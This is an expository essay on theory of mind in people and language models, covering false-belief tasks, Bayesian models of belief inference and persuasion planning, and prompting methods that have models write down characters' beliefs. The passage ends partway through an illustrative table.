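# Inferring beliefs from dialogue: does chain-of-thought reasoning help language models plan around other minds?

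## What does it take to follow, and to change, another person's beliefs in conversation?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to use those attributions in reasoning. People mostly do this without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. The term goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Developmental psychologists then asked the same about children, and more recently researchers have asked it about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

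In conversation, a speaker has to find out what a listener thinks and often wants to change it. Suppose Ines and Karl are going to the same wedding on Saturday. Ines has a ticket for the ten o'clock train and would like company, but Karl plans to take the nine. When she asks why, he says it's direct and he doesn't want to change trains with his suitcase. She asks two more questions and learns that he doesn't care about arriving early, since the ceremony is at two, and that he hasn't seen the notice about the engineering works. She tells him that on Saturday the nine stops halfway and passengers continue by bus, while the ten runs straight through, so he takes the ten.

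Karl's informational state is what he knows or believes. He wrongly believes that the nine is direct, and he doesn't know about the works. His motivational state is what he wants and how much he values each outcome. He cares a lot about avoiding a change and not at all about arriving early. Ines needed to know both states, because if Karl had cared mainly about arriving early, he might have stuck with the nine even after hearing the same true sentence about the bus. She couldn't infer either state from the situation, so she had to ask him questions before she could tell him anything useful.

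### Sally, Anne and nested beliefs

In the best-known test of theory of mind, children predict what a character will do without talking to her. Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The children then say where Sally will look when she comes back. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the original version of this false-belief task in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it two years later for use with autistic children. Four-year-olds tend to answer "in the basket", while younger children tend to name the box, where the chocolate really is. Children around the world make the same shift from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years.

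Bloom and German (2000) explain in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* why the belief has to be false. If the chocolate were still in the basket, a child could predict where Sally would search just by knowing where the chocolate is, without thinking about Sally. A correct answer suggests that the child is tracking Sally's belief only when that belief differs from reality.

Even so, Bloom and German thought psychologists relied too heavily on the task. A child must follow two characters through a story, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version about an outdated photograph, in which nobody believes anything false, so their failure with Sally may have little to do with minds. And children too young to pass the task can still adjust what they communicate to what a listener knows.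 In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf and later asked a parent for help getting it. They named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been out of the room when the toy was put away.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs, and the depth of nesting is called the order. "Karl thinks the nine is direct" is first order, and "Ines thinks Karl thinks the nine is direct" is second order. Second-order beliefs matter as soon as people suspect each other's motives. If Karl wondered whether Ines had invented the engineering works, he would be reasoning about what she wants him to believe.

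Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used a story that shows how people go wrong in following another person's beliefs. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her through the window, but she does not notice him. Later their mother, alone in the room, moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The children were asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The right answer is the drawer, because Ayla does not know that Murat saw her. Only 17 per cent of the answers from 72 children aged five and six were right. Of the wrong answers, 65 per cent named the toy box, where Murat believes the chocolate is, and 29 per cent named the TV stand, where it really is. So most of the children who failed could take Murat's view but did not consider what Ayla believed about it.

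### Recognising, predicting and intervening

Ines's morning illustrates three separate tasks. Belief recognition means saying what someone believes, such as whether Karl knows about the works. Behaviour prediction means saying what someone will do, given what they believe and want, such as which train Karl will take if nobody speaks to him. Intervention planning, the task Ines faced, means choosing questions, statements or actions that will change another person's beliefs and so their behaviour.

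Researchers who test language models use several sets of names for these tasks, and the sets do not match. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses very short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. Asking whether Mary is aware of the mould tests what the paper calls explicit theory of mind. Asking whether she will pay for the can or report it, or whether she acted reasonably in paying, tests applied theory of mind.

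Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, draw a different distinction, between literal and functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict others' beliefs and actions, so it covers both Mary's awareness and her purchase. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own conduct to a partner. Their example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move for 100 rounds. Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, yet its own play earned about as much as random choice would have. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch a "knowing-doing gap". Functional theory of mind still falls short of intervention planning, because playing paper against rock wins the round without changing what the opponent believes.

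A third set of terms comes from *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). It calls a task spectatorial when the person or model being tested stands outside the situation and answers questions about it. Planning theory of mind means using a causal understanding of minds to plan interventions during an interaction. The Sally and Anne story can be used to test either. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) makes it a planning task by placing the participant inside the scene with the job of giving Sally her false belief. In the paper's tasks, a model influences beliefs without persuading anyone through conversation, by moving objects and sending characters from room to room so that each sees only what the goal requires.

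| Task | Question about Karl | Gu and colleagues | Riemer and colleagues | Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief recognition | Does he know about the works? | explicit | literal | spectatorial |
| Behaviour prediction | Which train will he take? | applied | literal | spectatorial |
| Intervention planning | What should Ines ask him, and then tell him? | not covered | functional, in part | planning |

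### Theory of mind as a tool for planning

The idea of a planning theory of mind comes from Ho, Saxe and Cushman's *Planning with Theory of Mind* (2022). They observe that psychologists since 1978 have treated theory of mind mainly as a tool for prediction. But people also use what they know about minds to change them, and they argue that changing minds makes demands that prediction does not.

In their example, Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north. She might reason that he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is still where he saw it. Or she might have noticed, over many lunches, that Harold goes to the last place he saw the truck. With that rule, she could pass the false-belief task without considering his beliefs. Moore and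 colleagues raise the same objection to the Sally-Anne task, where the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer. They call the ability to use such rules associative theory of mind, and reserve causal theory of mind for an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour.

Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find his lunch. She can't work out what to do from the rule about where he last saw the truck, and other reliable predictors can mislead her. Say that Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his using that door predicts very well that he will go south. Today the truck is in the south lot, but Harold believes it is in the north lot. If Grace urges him to use the south door, he will step out and turn north, because he goes where he believes the truck is, whichever door he uses. If Grace understands this, she will tell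 him to look out of the south window so that he sees the truck.

Ho and colleagues then make Grace's problem harder. She must get Harold to the truck without tipping off Luke, who shares their office, so she announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes. No record of past lunches would connect T-shirts with Lebanese food. Grace finds this plan by working out how a new belief would combine with a desire only Harold has.

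People can also influence each other with less effort, through habit. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may come to use it more often without any idea of what he is thinking. Ho and colleagues think that such habits account for a large part of daily social life, and that people turn to a causal model mainly when a goal or an obstacle is new.

This concession leaves open how an observer can tell whether someone who changes another person's mind planned it or fell back on a habit, as a salesman with one good speech might. Ho and colleagues list this among their own open questions, but Riemer and colleagues doubt that it matters. They note that in reinforcement learning, methods that build a model of the world can produce the same behaviour as methods that don't, so they would judge an agent by how well it adapts, regardless of what it represents. That seems fair when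 an agent has hundreds of rounds to learn a partner's ways. But Ines had one conversation, and a habit formed on other people would have worked only by luck. A test for planning should therefore change what the other party knows and wants from one round to the next, so that no stock speech keeps working. The MindGames persuasion experiments of Moore and colleagues follow that principle.

Planning of this sort takes more work than prediction, which can stop once the most likely outcome is clear. A planner usually wants something that would not happen by itself, so they have to simulate many possible moves to find one that brings it about, and hold the candidates in mind while comparing them. The work grows when the other person's mental states are hidden. Ines used three questions and one statement to do everything that *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper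 and colleagues, 2025) lists for a persuader in that situation: realise that the other party may have different information and values, identify which of these matter, design questions that reveal them, judge when the answers are sufficient, and choose what to disclose by working out how the other party would respond.

### Why written reasoning might help

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Left to itself, a model may go straight to an answer. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) describes how the technique developed. Researchers first put a few worked examples in the prompt, with the steps written out, and models that imitated the format did better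 at mathematics and logic. Others then found that "let's think step by step" could get models to write out the steps without any examples.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, need no such prompt. Their developers train them to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, using reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check. The chain of thought from one run is called a reasoning trace. Many of these models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which roughly controls how much they write before answering. Some let users turn reasoning off, so experimenters can compare the same model with and without it.

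Chain-of-thought reasoning may help a model follow nested beliefs by reducing how much it has to remember. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, tested 89 Turkish children between four and eight. The best predictor of success with second-order false beliefs was a task in which a child had to process sentences while remembering material from them; plain recall of word lists mattered less. They explain this by proposing that a child has to process a nested belief one piece at a time. To say where Mary thinks John will look for the chocolate, a child can go through four simple thoughts: John knows it is in the toy box; Mary does not know this; Mary knows he put it in the drawer earlier; so Mary thinks he will look in the drawer. A child may forget the first thought before reaching the fourth, whereas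 a model that writes all four down still has them in its context when it answers. The parallel between children and language models is only suggestive, but Moore and colleagues made the same connection in 2025 when they credited reasoning models with a "much-expanded working memory".

Written reasoning also lets a model compare alternatives. Before speaking to Karl, it could write that a remark about ticket prices would probably not sway him but that news of the bus would. Ho and colleagues say planning requires this kind of simulation, although they write about people and do not discuss chains of thought.

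However, chain-of-thought reasoning may not help. De Haan and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at reaching answers it could already reach, and that a reasoning trace does not always contain the reasoning that produced the answer. The classic tests also leave little room for improvement. Claude scored full marks on the team's first- and second-order versions of the Sally and Anne test, both with and without reasoning.

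Intervention planning has a further difficulty that recognition and prediction from a finished story do not, because the planner may need information that the other person hasn't yet given. The story about Sally contains everything needed to answer the question about her, and a longer chain of thought can go over it again. But Ines could not know that Karl disliked changing trains with a suitcase until he mentioned it. Even if she had carefully considered every reason a man might have for taking the nine o'clock, she would still have had to ask him which was his.

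## How can a hidden belief be inferred from what someone says?

When Ines asked Karl why he was taking the nine o'clock train, he said, among other things, that it was direct. She couldn't observe what he knew or wanted, but that reply was much more likely given some knowledge and goals than others. The Bayesian approach to theory of mind makes this comparison using probabilities. An observer lists the mental states the other person might be in, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities every time the person says or does something.

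Write b for Karl's informational state and d for his motivational state. Before he speaks, Ines has a prior, P(b, d), which is how probable she thinks each combination is. She also needs a likelihood, P(u | b, d), which is the probability that someone in that state would give the reply u to the question she asked. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, her revised probability for each combination:

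P(b, d | u) ∝ P(u | b, d) × P(b, d)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Ines multiplies, then divides each product by the sum of the products so the results add up to one.

Suppose she initially thinks Karl is equally likely to care about avoiding a change or about arriving early, and that there is an 80 per cent chance he hasn't seen the notice about the engineering works. The third column below shows her guesses about how likely each version of Karl is to say "it's direct".

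| Karl's state | Prior | Likelihood of "it's direct" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids changes, hasn't seen the notice | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.845 |
| Avoids changes, has seen it | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Wants to arrive early, hasn't seen it | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Wants to arrive early, has seen it | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

This reply changes Ines's view of both states. The probability that Karl mainly wants to avoid a change rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and the probability that he hasn't seen the notice rises from 0.8 to 0.99, because someone who had seen it probably wouldn't call the train direct. This posterior becomes her prior at the next turn. If Karl adds that he doesn't mind when he gets there, and Ines thinks he is ten times as likely to say that if he mainly wants to avoid a change than if he doesn't, the probability that he does rises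 from 0.85 to 0.98.

All of this depends on the likelihoods, which Ines simply guessed. A theory of mind needs some principle for working them out.

### Running a plan backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assumed that people act roughly rationally. They started with an ordinary planning model, which takes a goal and a map and works out which moves reach the goal most efficiently. Since people don't always make the best move, the model gives each move a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. This gives the probability of any series of moves, given a goal. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the likely goals from the moves someone made, which is why the method is called "inverse planning".

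In one of their experiments, 16 people watched dots, described as aliens, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused at various points so that viewers could rate which goal the alien was after. They rated goals A and B about the same while the path led equally well to both. Their uncertainty disappeared once the alien had passed the obstacle and taken a step towards one of them. The model's posterior changed in the same way, and it fitted the ratings best when the model allowed aliens to change goals occasionally.

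The observer can use the same posterior to predict what an agent will do next. For each goal, the observer works out how likely each next move is, then averages these probabilities across goals, weighted by how probable each goal now looks. In this framework, predicting behaviour takes only this one extra calculation once the observer has recognised the agent's mental state.

The aliens could see the whole maze, so they had no false beliefs to infer. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added beliefs, using a scenario in which a student looks for lunch. He leaves his office and sees the Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears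 in the scene.

To reach that conclusion, the model needs two Bayesian updates, one inside the other. The student has his own beliefs about where the trucks are and revises them as he walks:

b_t(y) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y) × b_{t−1}(y)

Here y is a possible arrangement of trucks, x_t is where he is standing and o_t is what he can see from there. The observer simulates this update for every initial belief and set of tastes the student might have had, checks how well each pair explains his route, and applies Bayes' rule to the pairs. Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together because different combinations of them can lead to the same action. A student who walks to a library on a Sunday may think it is open, or he may be nearly sure it is closed but need a book badly enough to try anyway.

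Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared the model with people's ratings across 73 such scenes. Its estimates correlated with theirs at 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he had believed. A simpler version, in which the student always knows where the trucks are, reached 0.72 for desires but showed no correlation for beliefs. A rule of thumb based only on the direction of movement, the associative shortcut that worried Moore and colleagues, used ten weights fitted to the ratings. It nearly matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but reached only 0.62 on desires. It did worse in a second experiment, where 176 people inferred the locations of three unseen food carts from the path of someone who could see them. There the full model scored 0.91 and the rule of thumb 0.61,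 even with 48 fitted weights. An animated figure has no actual beliefs, so these numbers measure agreement with human judgement and cannot show that either the people or the model were right.

Baker and colleagues (2011) suggest why beliefs are harder to infer than desires. If someone reaches for a glass, the movement shows that she wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass. She could say what she thinks is in it, so conversation offers evidence about beliefs that movement does not, as long as the observer has a theory of why people say what they say.

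### Treating a sentence as a move

The rational speech act framework, which Goodman and Frank (2016) set out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, is such a theory. It treats speaking as another kind of rational action. A speaker who knows the state of the world w chooses an utterance u with probability proportional to exp(α × U), where α has the same role as β. The utility U is the logarithm of the probability that a listener who takes words literally would give to w after hearing u, minus a penalty for any effort it takes to say u. The real listener then works backwards from u to infer w.

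In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) works through an example with four cookies. Alex has eaten between zero and four of them, with each number equally likely, and the speaker can say that Alex ate "none", "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" gives one, two, three and four cookies a probability of 0.25 each. If Alex ate all four, this listener would assign the correct number a probability of 1 after hearing "all", but only 0.25 after hearing "some". With α at one and no utterance costs, the speaker therefore says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. A listener who knows this and hears "some" gives four cookies a probability of 0.2 / 3.2, or about 0.06, and so infers that Alex probably didn't eat them all, even though the literal meaning of "some" allows it.

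Ines can apply the same reasoning to what Karl left out. If he had cared about arriving early, he would probably have mentioned the arrival time, so her table gives him only a 0.10 chance of talking about directness in that case.

### Deciding what to ask

So far Ines has only drawn conclusions. The formal definition in Cuzzolin's *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (2026) also covers drawing conclusions about an agent but not choosing what to say to it. It defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping f: A × E → M from agents and their environments to models. Each model m: E → O maps an environment to a set of "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, its next decision or its emotional state. The definition includes belief recognition and behaviour prediction, and the Bayesian account is one way to make it concrete. Only one of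 the eight principles that accompany the definition leaves room for asking questions, by calling for new evidence when several hypotheses remain open. Cuzzolin gives the example of a friend who taps nervously on the table and may be either bored or worried; a careful question could settle which.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, includes such questions in the calculation. It describes a decision-maker who cannot see the state of the world directly. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a set of observations with their probabilities in each state, and a reward for each action in each state. For Ines, the hidden state includes what Karl knows and wants. Her actions are questions and statements, her observations are his replies, and she gets a reward if he takes the ten. She assigns probabilities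 to his possible states and revises them after each reply. These probabilities sum up everything useful in the conversation so far, so she can plan from them without going back over it.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the standard formula for the value of such a set of probabilities. With B for Ines's current probabilities, it reads:

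V(B) = max over actions a of [ R(B, a) + γ × Σ P(o | B, a) × V(B′) ]

R(B, a) is the immediate reward she expects from the action. The sum runs over the replies o she might get, B′ is her posterior after each reply, and γ discounts later rewards. A question brings no immediate reward and may carry a penalty, so its value comes entirely from the second term, because some replies would lead her to a better next move. Ines therefore doesn't need to value information for its own sake. Similarly, if there were a window nearby, the model student in Baker and colleagues' 2017 study would sometimes go to it to check for a truck, just because he wanted lunch.

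The usual illustration is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. The player gains 10 for opening the prize's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. Listening for a growl loses 1 and identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. After one growl, opening the other door would lose 6.5 on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5), so the player should listen again. After two growls from the same side, the player can be 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door would gain about 6.7 on average. But if the game ends after the next move, listening is useless, because the player has no chance to act on what they hear.

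### When a question is worth its cost

Persuasion has the same structure. Suppose a listener cares about either speed or cost, each with probability 0.5, and the persuader has one fact about each. The persuader wins the listener over by presenting the fact that matches what they care about, but loses them for good by presenting the wrong one. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0.

A persuader who makes a pitch without asking anything wins half the time, because the listener is equally likely to care more about speed or cost. Suppose the persuader first asks which matters more, and the listener answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the answer is "speed", the probability that the listener really cares more about speed is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.9. The same goes for "cost", so a persuader who follows the answer wins 90 per cent of the time. If a win counts as 1 and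 asking loses 0.05 in time or goodwill, the expected payoff is 0.85, which is 0.35 more than without asking. Language models that don't ask miss this gain, and Moore and colleagues found that many don't.

Suppose the persuader starts with a hunch that the listener cares about speed, with probability p of at least 0.5. Telling at once wins with probability p. Asking and following the answer wins with probability 0.9 for any p, because the answer is right nine times in ten whichever thing the listener cares about. Subtracting the 0.05 penalty for asking leaves 0.85, so asking is better only when p is below 0.85.

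| Probability of "speed" before asking | Value of telling at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In the last row, asking a question would be worthless even without the 0.05 penalty, because no possible answer would change the persuader's next move. If the listener answered "cost", the probability of "speed" would fall only to 0.68, and the persuader should still talk about speed.

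These figures assume the persuader can ask only one question. If they can ask two, the second isn't worth asking, because an answer that contradicts the first returns them to even odds, and overall they win no more often than before. If they can ask three and the listener's mistakes are independent, the second question becomes worth asking because the third can break a tie. The best plan is then to stop as soon as two answers agree, which raises the value from 0.85 to about 0.86. A persuader who looked only one question ahead would miss this small gain.

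### When Karl thinks about Ines

A POMDP that covers telling as well as asking has to model how a statement changes the listener. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi do this with interactive POMDPs, where the hidden state includes a model of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs and preferences. They assume that one agent can change another's beliefs only through something the other observes, which rules out "mind control". Ines can therefore influence Karl's belief about the nine only by telling him about the bus, and she has to work out how he would update after hearing it.

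Karl may be modelling Ines too. If he suspects that she invented the engineering works to get company, she has to plan around his beliefs about her motives. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi handle this with levels. An agent at level 0 treats other people as noise in the environment. An agent at level 1 models others as level 0, an agent at level 2 models them as up to level 1, and so on. Level 1 is enough for Ines if Karl takes her at her word, but she needs level 2 if he is wondering about her motives.

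Each level multiplies the work. To plan at level 2 with ten candidate models of Karl, Ines has to solve each Karl's planning problem, which first requires solving that Karl's ten candidate models of Ines. With M candidates at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, so ten candidates give about 100 problems at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP is hard to solve exactly, and with an unlimited horizon no algorithm can solve every case. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) notes that memory needs also grow exponentially with the number of agents, and cites a method that finds good plans for one agent among four others when the problem has no special structure to exploit. Stopping at a fixed level keeps the work finite, but someone who reasons one level deeper can then outguess the agent.

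In ordinary conversation, people may reason only a few levels deep about each other's thinking. Goodman and Frank report that in several signalling games, participants did no better than chance when the right interpretation needed more recursion than the basic speaker and listener use. A later study found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15 per cent of participants.

### Where the models break down

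The cookie example works because the speaker has only three sentences to choose from and everyone knows what they mean. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) names this known, fixed set of utterances as a key limitation of the framework. Karl could have answered Ines in countless ways, and nobody has a table of how likely each answer would be for each belief he might hold. If Ines misjudges these likelihoods, Bayes' rule will carry the error into her posterior. Systems such as *AutoToM* (2025) combine inverse planning with a language model, which can supply the hypotheses and estimate the missing probabilities, but the accuracy of the inference then depends on those estimates.

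Insincere speakers cause a different problem. In the basic rational speech act model, as Degen explains, the speaker never considers a literally false sentence. The model can be extended to speakers with incomplete knowledge, and could then treat Karl's false claim that the nine is direct as an honest mistake, but it cannot represent a lie. Suppose Karl actually wants to travel alone and "it's direct" is a polite excuse. Ines's table has no row for that possibility, so its prior probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood. She would grow steadily more confident in the wrong explanation.

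Adding the missing row helps only if excuses sound different from reasons. If Karl would say "it's direct" just as often whether he wanted to be alone or hated changing trains, his reply can't help her tell which motive he has. She would learn more from watching him take the nine after hearing about the bus. Researchers have built models of speakers with other motives, including kindness, which Goodman and Frank say can produce polite behaviour, but the listener still has to know which motives to consider.

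The number of possible mental states also grows quickly. In the 2011 lunch study, Baker and colleagues allowed seven strengths of desire for each of three trucks, which gives 343 combinations of desires before counting any beliefs. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) consider people deciding whether to flee a wildfire, who hold several beliefs at once, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured". With K yes-or-no beliefs there are 2^K combinations, which is 1,024 for ten beliefs and more than a billion for thirty.

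One remedy is to track each belief separately, so that thirty yes-or-no beliefs would need only thirty probabilities. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) does this for the locations of individual objects, which may be reasonable for beliefs about where the milk and the keys are. Chen and colleagues argue that it fails for decisions like evacuation, where one belief can strengthen or weaken another and people act on the combination. Someone who thinks the fire is close may stay if they also think the road is blocked, and two separate probabilities would not show whether the same person holds both beliefs.

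## What do systems gain by writing beliefs down?

Since 2023, researchers have devised procedures that make a language model write down a character's beliefs, or the events that shaped them, before it answers a question about that character. Most need no training. They consist of a few prompts, sometimes with ordinary code in between, and start from a finished text such as a story or transcript.

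### Hiding what a character missed

The simplest method, SimToM (2024), takes a story and a question about one character. It first prompts the model to copy out only the events that the character knows about, then prompts it to answer the question from that shorter story. For Sally, the shorter story ends when she leaves the room and mentions only the basket, so the box can't distract the model.

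If the model filters badly, though, it can't correct the mistake later, because it answers from the shorter story alone. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shows this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one story, Liam is in the front yard, where a radish is in a crate. He leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The model deleted Owen's move, as it should, but it also deleted the sentence about the crate, and then answered that Liam would look in the bottle. In 18 per cent of 50 such questions, the model kept an event the character had missed, and in 30 per cent it deleted one the character knew about.

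Jeon and Lee's own method, PICTURE, keeps the whole story. It first prompts the model to think step by step about what the character does and does not know, then prompts it for the final answer. For Liam, the model wrote that he knows the radish is in the crate and doesn't know about Owen's move. With this method, the two error rates fell to 2 and 6 per cent.

The table shows percentage accuracy on questions about false beliefs. ToMi uses template stories like Liam's, BigToM uses more natural short stories, and FANToM uses conversations that people leave and rejoin. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and Qwen3-8B is a small open model.

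| Model | Benchmark | Chain of thought | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | BigToM | 90.2 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | ToMi | 83.3 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | FANToM | 76.8 | 79.6 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BigToM | 73.3 | 74.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | ToMi | 72.0 | 75.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | FANToM | 59.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 |

SimToM has no chain of thought, so the comparison with PICTURE isn't quite fair. Jeon and Lee therefore gave GPT-3.5 Turbo both filtering and chain of thought. It scored 74.2 per cent on BigToM, still well below the 86.0 it reached with PICTURE. When they had the model write out what the character didn't know and then delete the unknown events, its FANToM score dropped from 58.1 to 34.6, so for these models, at least, stating what a character missed works better than removing it.

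PICTURE still makes mistakes on questions about what one person thinks another believes. Its prompt covers only one character, and in a sample of its failures, the model sometimes skipped a necessary step, often on these questions.

### Perspectives inside perspectives

SymbolicToM, from 2023, was an early attempt to record such nested beliefs. It reads a story one sentence at a time and updates separate graphs for what each character believes and what each character thinks the others believe. To answer a question, it looks up the graph for the characters named in the question. According to *AutoToM*, SymbolicToM scores 98.6 per cent on ToMi, but its design is specific to that kind of story.

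In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) construct only the perspectives a question requires, building each from the one before. The story of Murat and Ayla shows why the order matters. Murat puts chocolate in the drawer and leaves, Ayla moves it to the toy box without noticing him at the window, and their mother later moves it to the TV stand. The question, which most five- and six-year-olds got wrong, is where Ayla thinks Murat will look.

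The method, RecToM, would first have the language model turn each sentence into facts about who and what is where. Code then compiles these facts into a list of states, one after each event. To build Ayla's perspective, the language model judges which states and events she could observe, and where she could observe nothing, her last belief carries forward. Her perspective therefore omits Murat at the window and the mother's move. RecToM then builds Murat's perspective from Ayla's list, not the full story. In her version, he left while the chocolate was in the drawer and has seen nothing since, so the last entry puts it in the drawer. The final step is to ask where the chocolate is according to that entry. Building Murat's perspective from the full story would have given the wrong answer, the toy box.

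Lei and colleagues tested this on 400 questions from Hi-ToM, a benchmark that goes up to fourth-order beliefs and offers 15 possible answers to each question. With plain chain of thought, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, got 77.75 per cent right overall and only 60 per cent at second order. With RecToM, it got 100 per cent. The open model Qwen3.5-27B rose from 90.5 to 100 per cent. On FANToM, GPT-5.4 rose from 88.0 to 97.5 per cent. On BigToM, it was already at 99.0 per cent, with almost no room to improve. RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question on average, compared with 600 for chain of thought.

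The method also relies on rules about who can observe what, which the task supplies. In Hi-ToM, for example, every character knows whenever anyone enters or leaves a room, which isn't true in ordinary life. The method treats any fact missing from a character's final state as something the character believes is false. That would work for Karl, who had never heard of the engineering works and assumed there were none, but it can't record that someone is unsure.

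Dynamic epistemic logic can record doubt because it represents a person's beliefs by the possible worlds she can't rule out. Agent a believes φ if φ is true in every world that a considers possible. An event updates the worlds by replacing them with new ones, each of which pairs an old world w with an event e that could have happened in it. From the pair (w, e), agent a considers another pair (v, f) possible if she already considered v possible from w and, when e happens, thinks it may have been f. When Anne moves the chocolate, Sally thinks that nothing has happened, so the chocolate is still in the basket in every world she considers possible.

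In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used this logic to train a scorer. They generated 20,000 stories with the Hi-ToM script, had GPT-4o-mini reason through them step by step, and used a simulator to mark each belief GPT-4o-mini wrote down as right or wrong. The scorer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, learned to predict those marks. To answer a new question, a small model writes up to 1,024 chains of reasoning, the scorer rates every step, and the program picks the answer whose chains have the highest combined score. Average accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 47.4 to 81.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and from 75.1 to 84.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Picking the most frequent answer instead did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the small models repeated the same mistakes.

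These gains probably overstate how well the method works. The scorer is larger than the models it helps, and it was trained on stories generated by the same script as the test. The published figures also use whichever of four ways of combining the step scores did best.

### Several guesses at once

In all the stories so far, a careful reader can work out each belief from who was present. People's remarks leave more room for doubt, which favors the Bayesian approach because it can keep several explanations open. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to plain text in a procedure called thought tracing. The procedure takes a text and the name of one person in it, and adds notes on what that person was thinking at each point. A model can then use the annotated text to answer questions.

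Suppose Ines, Karl and Petra are discussing how to get from the station to the wedding. Petra says that the shuttle leaves from the main entrance. Karl goes out to take a call. While he is away, Petra reads out a message saying that the shuttle now leaves from the car park. Karl comes back and tells Ines that he'll wait for her at the main entrance.

To trace Karl's thoughts, the language model first marks which sentences contain something he does or says. It then lists what he perceived, which includes Petra's first remark but not the message. It uses the opening to write four hypotheses about his beliefs, each with a weight of 0.25. At every later step, it rewrites each hypothesis to reflect what has happened since. When Karl acts, it also estimates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely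 (below 10%)". His going out to take a call is about equally likely under all four, so the weights stay about equal. His remark when he returns is more likely under some hypotheses than others, so the weights change. The likelihoods in this example are illustrative.

| Hypothesis when Karl returns | Likelihood of his remark | New weight |
|---|---|---|
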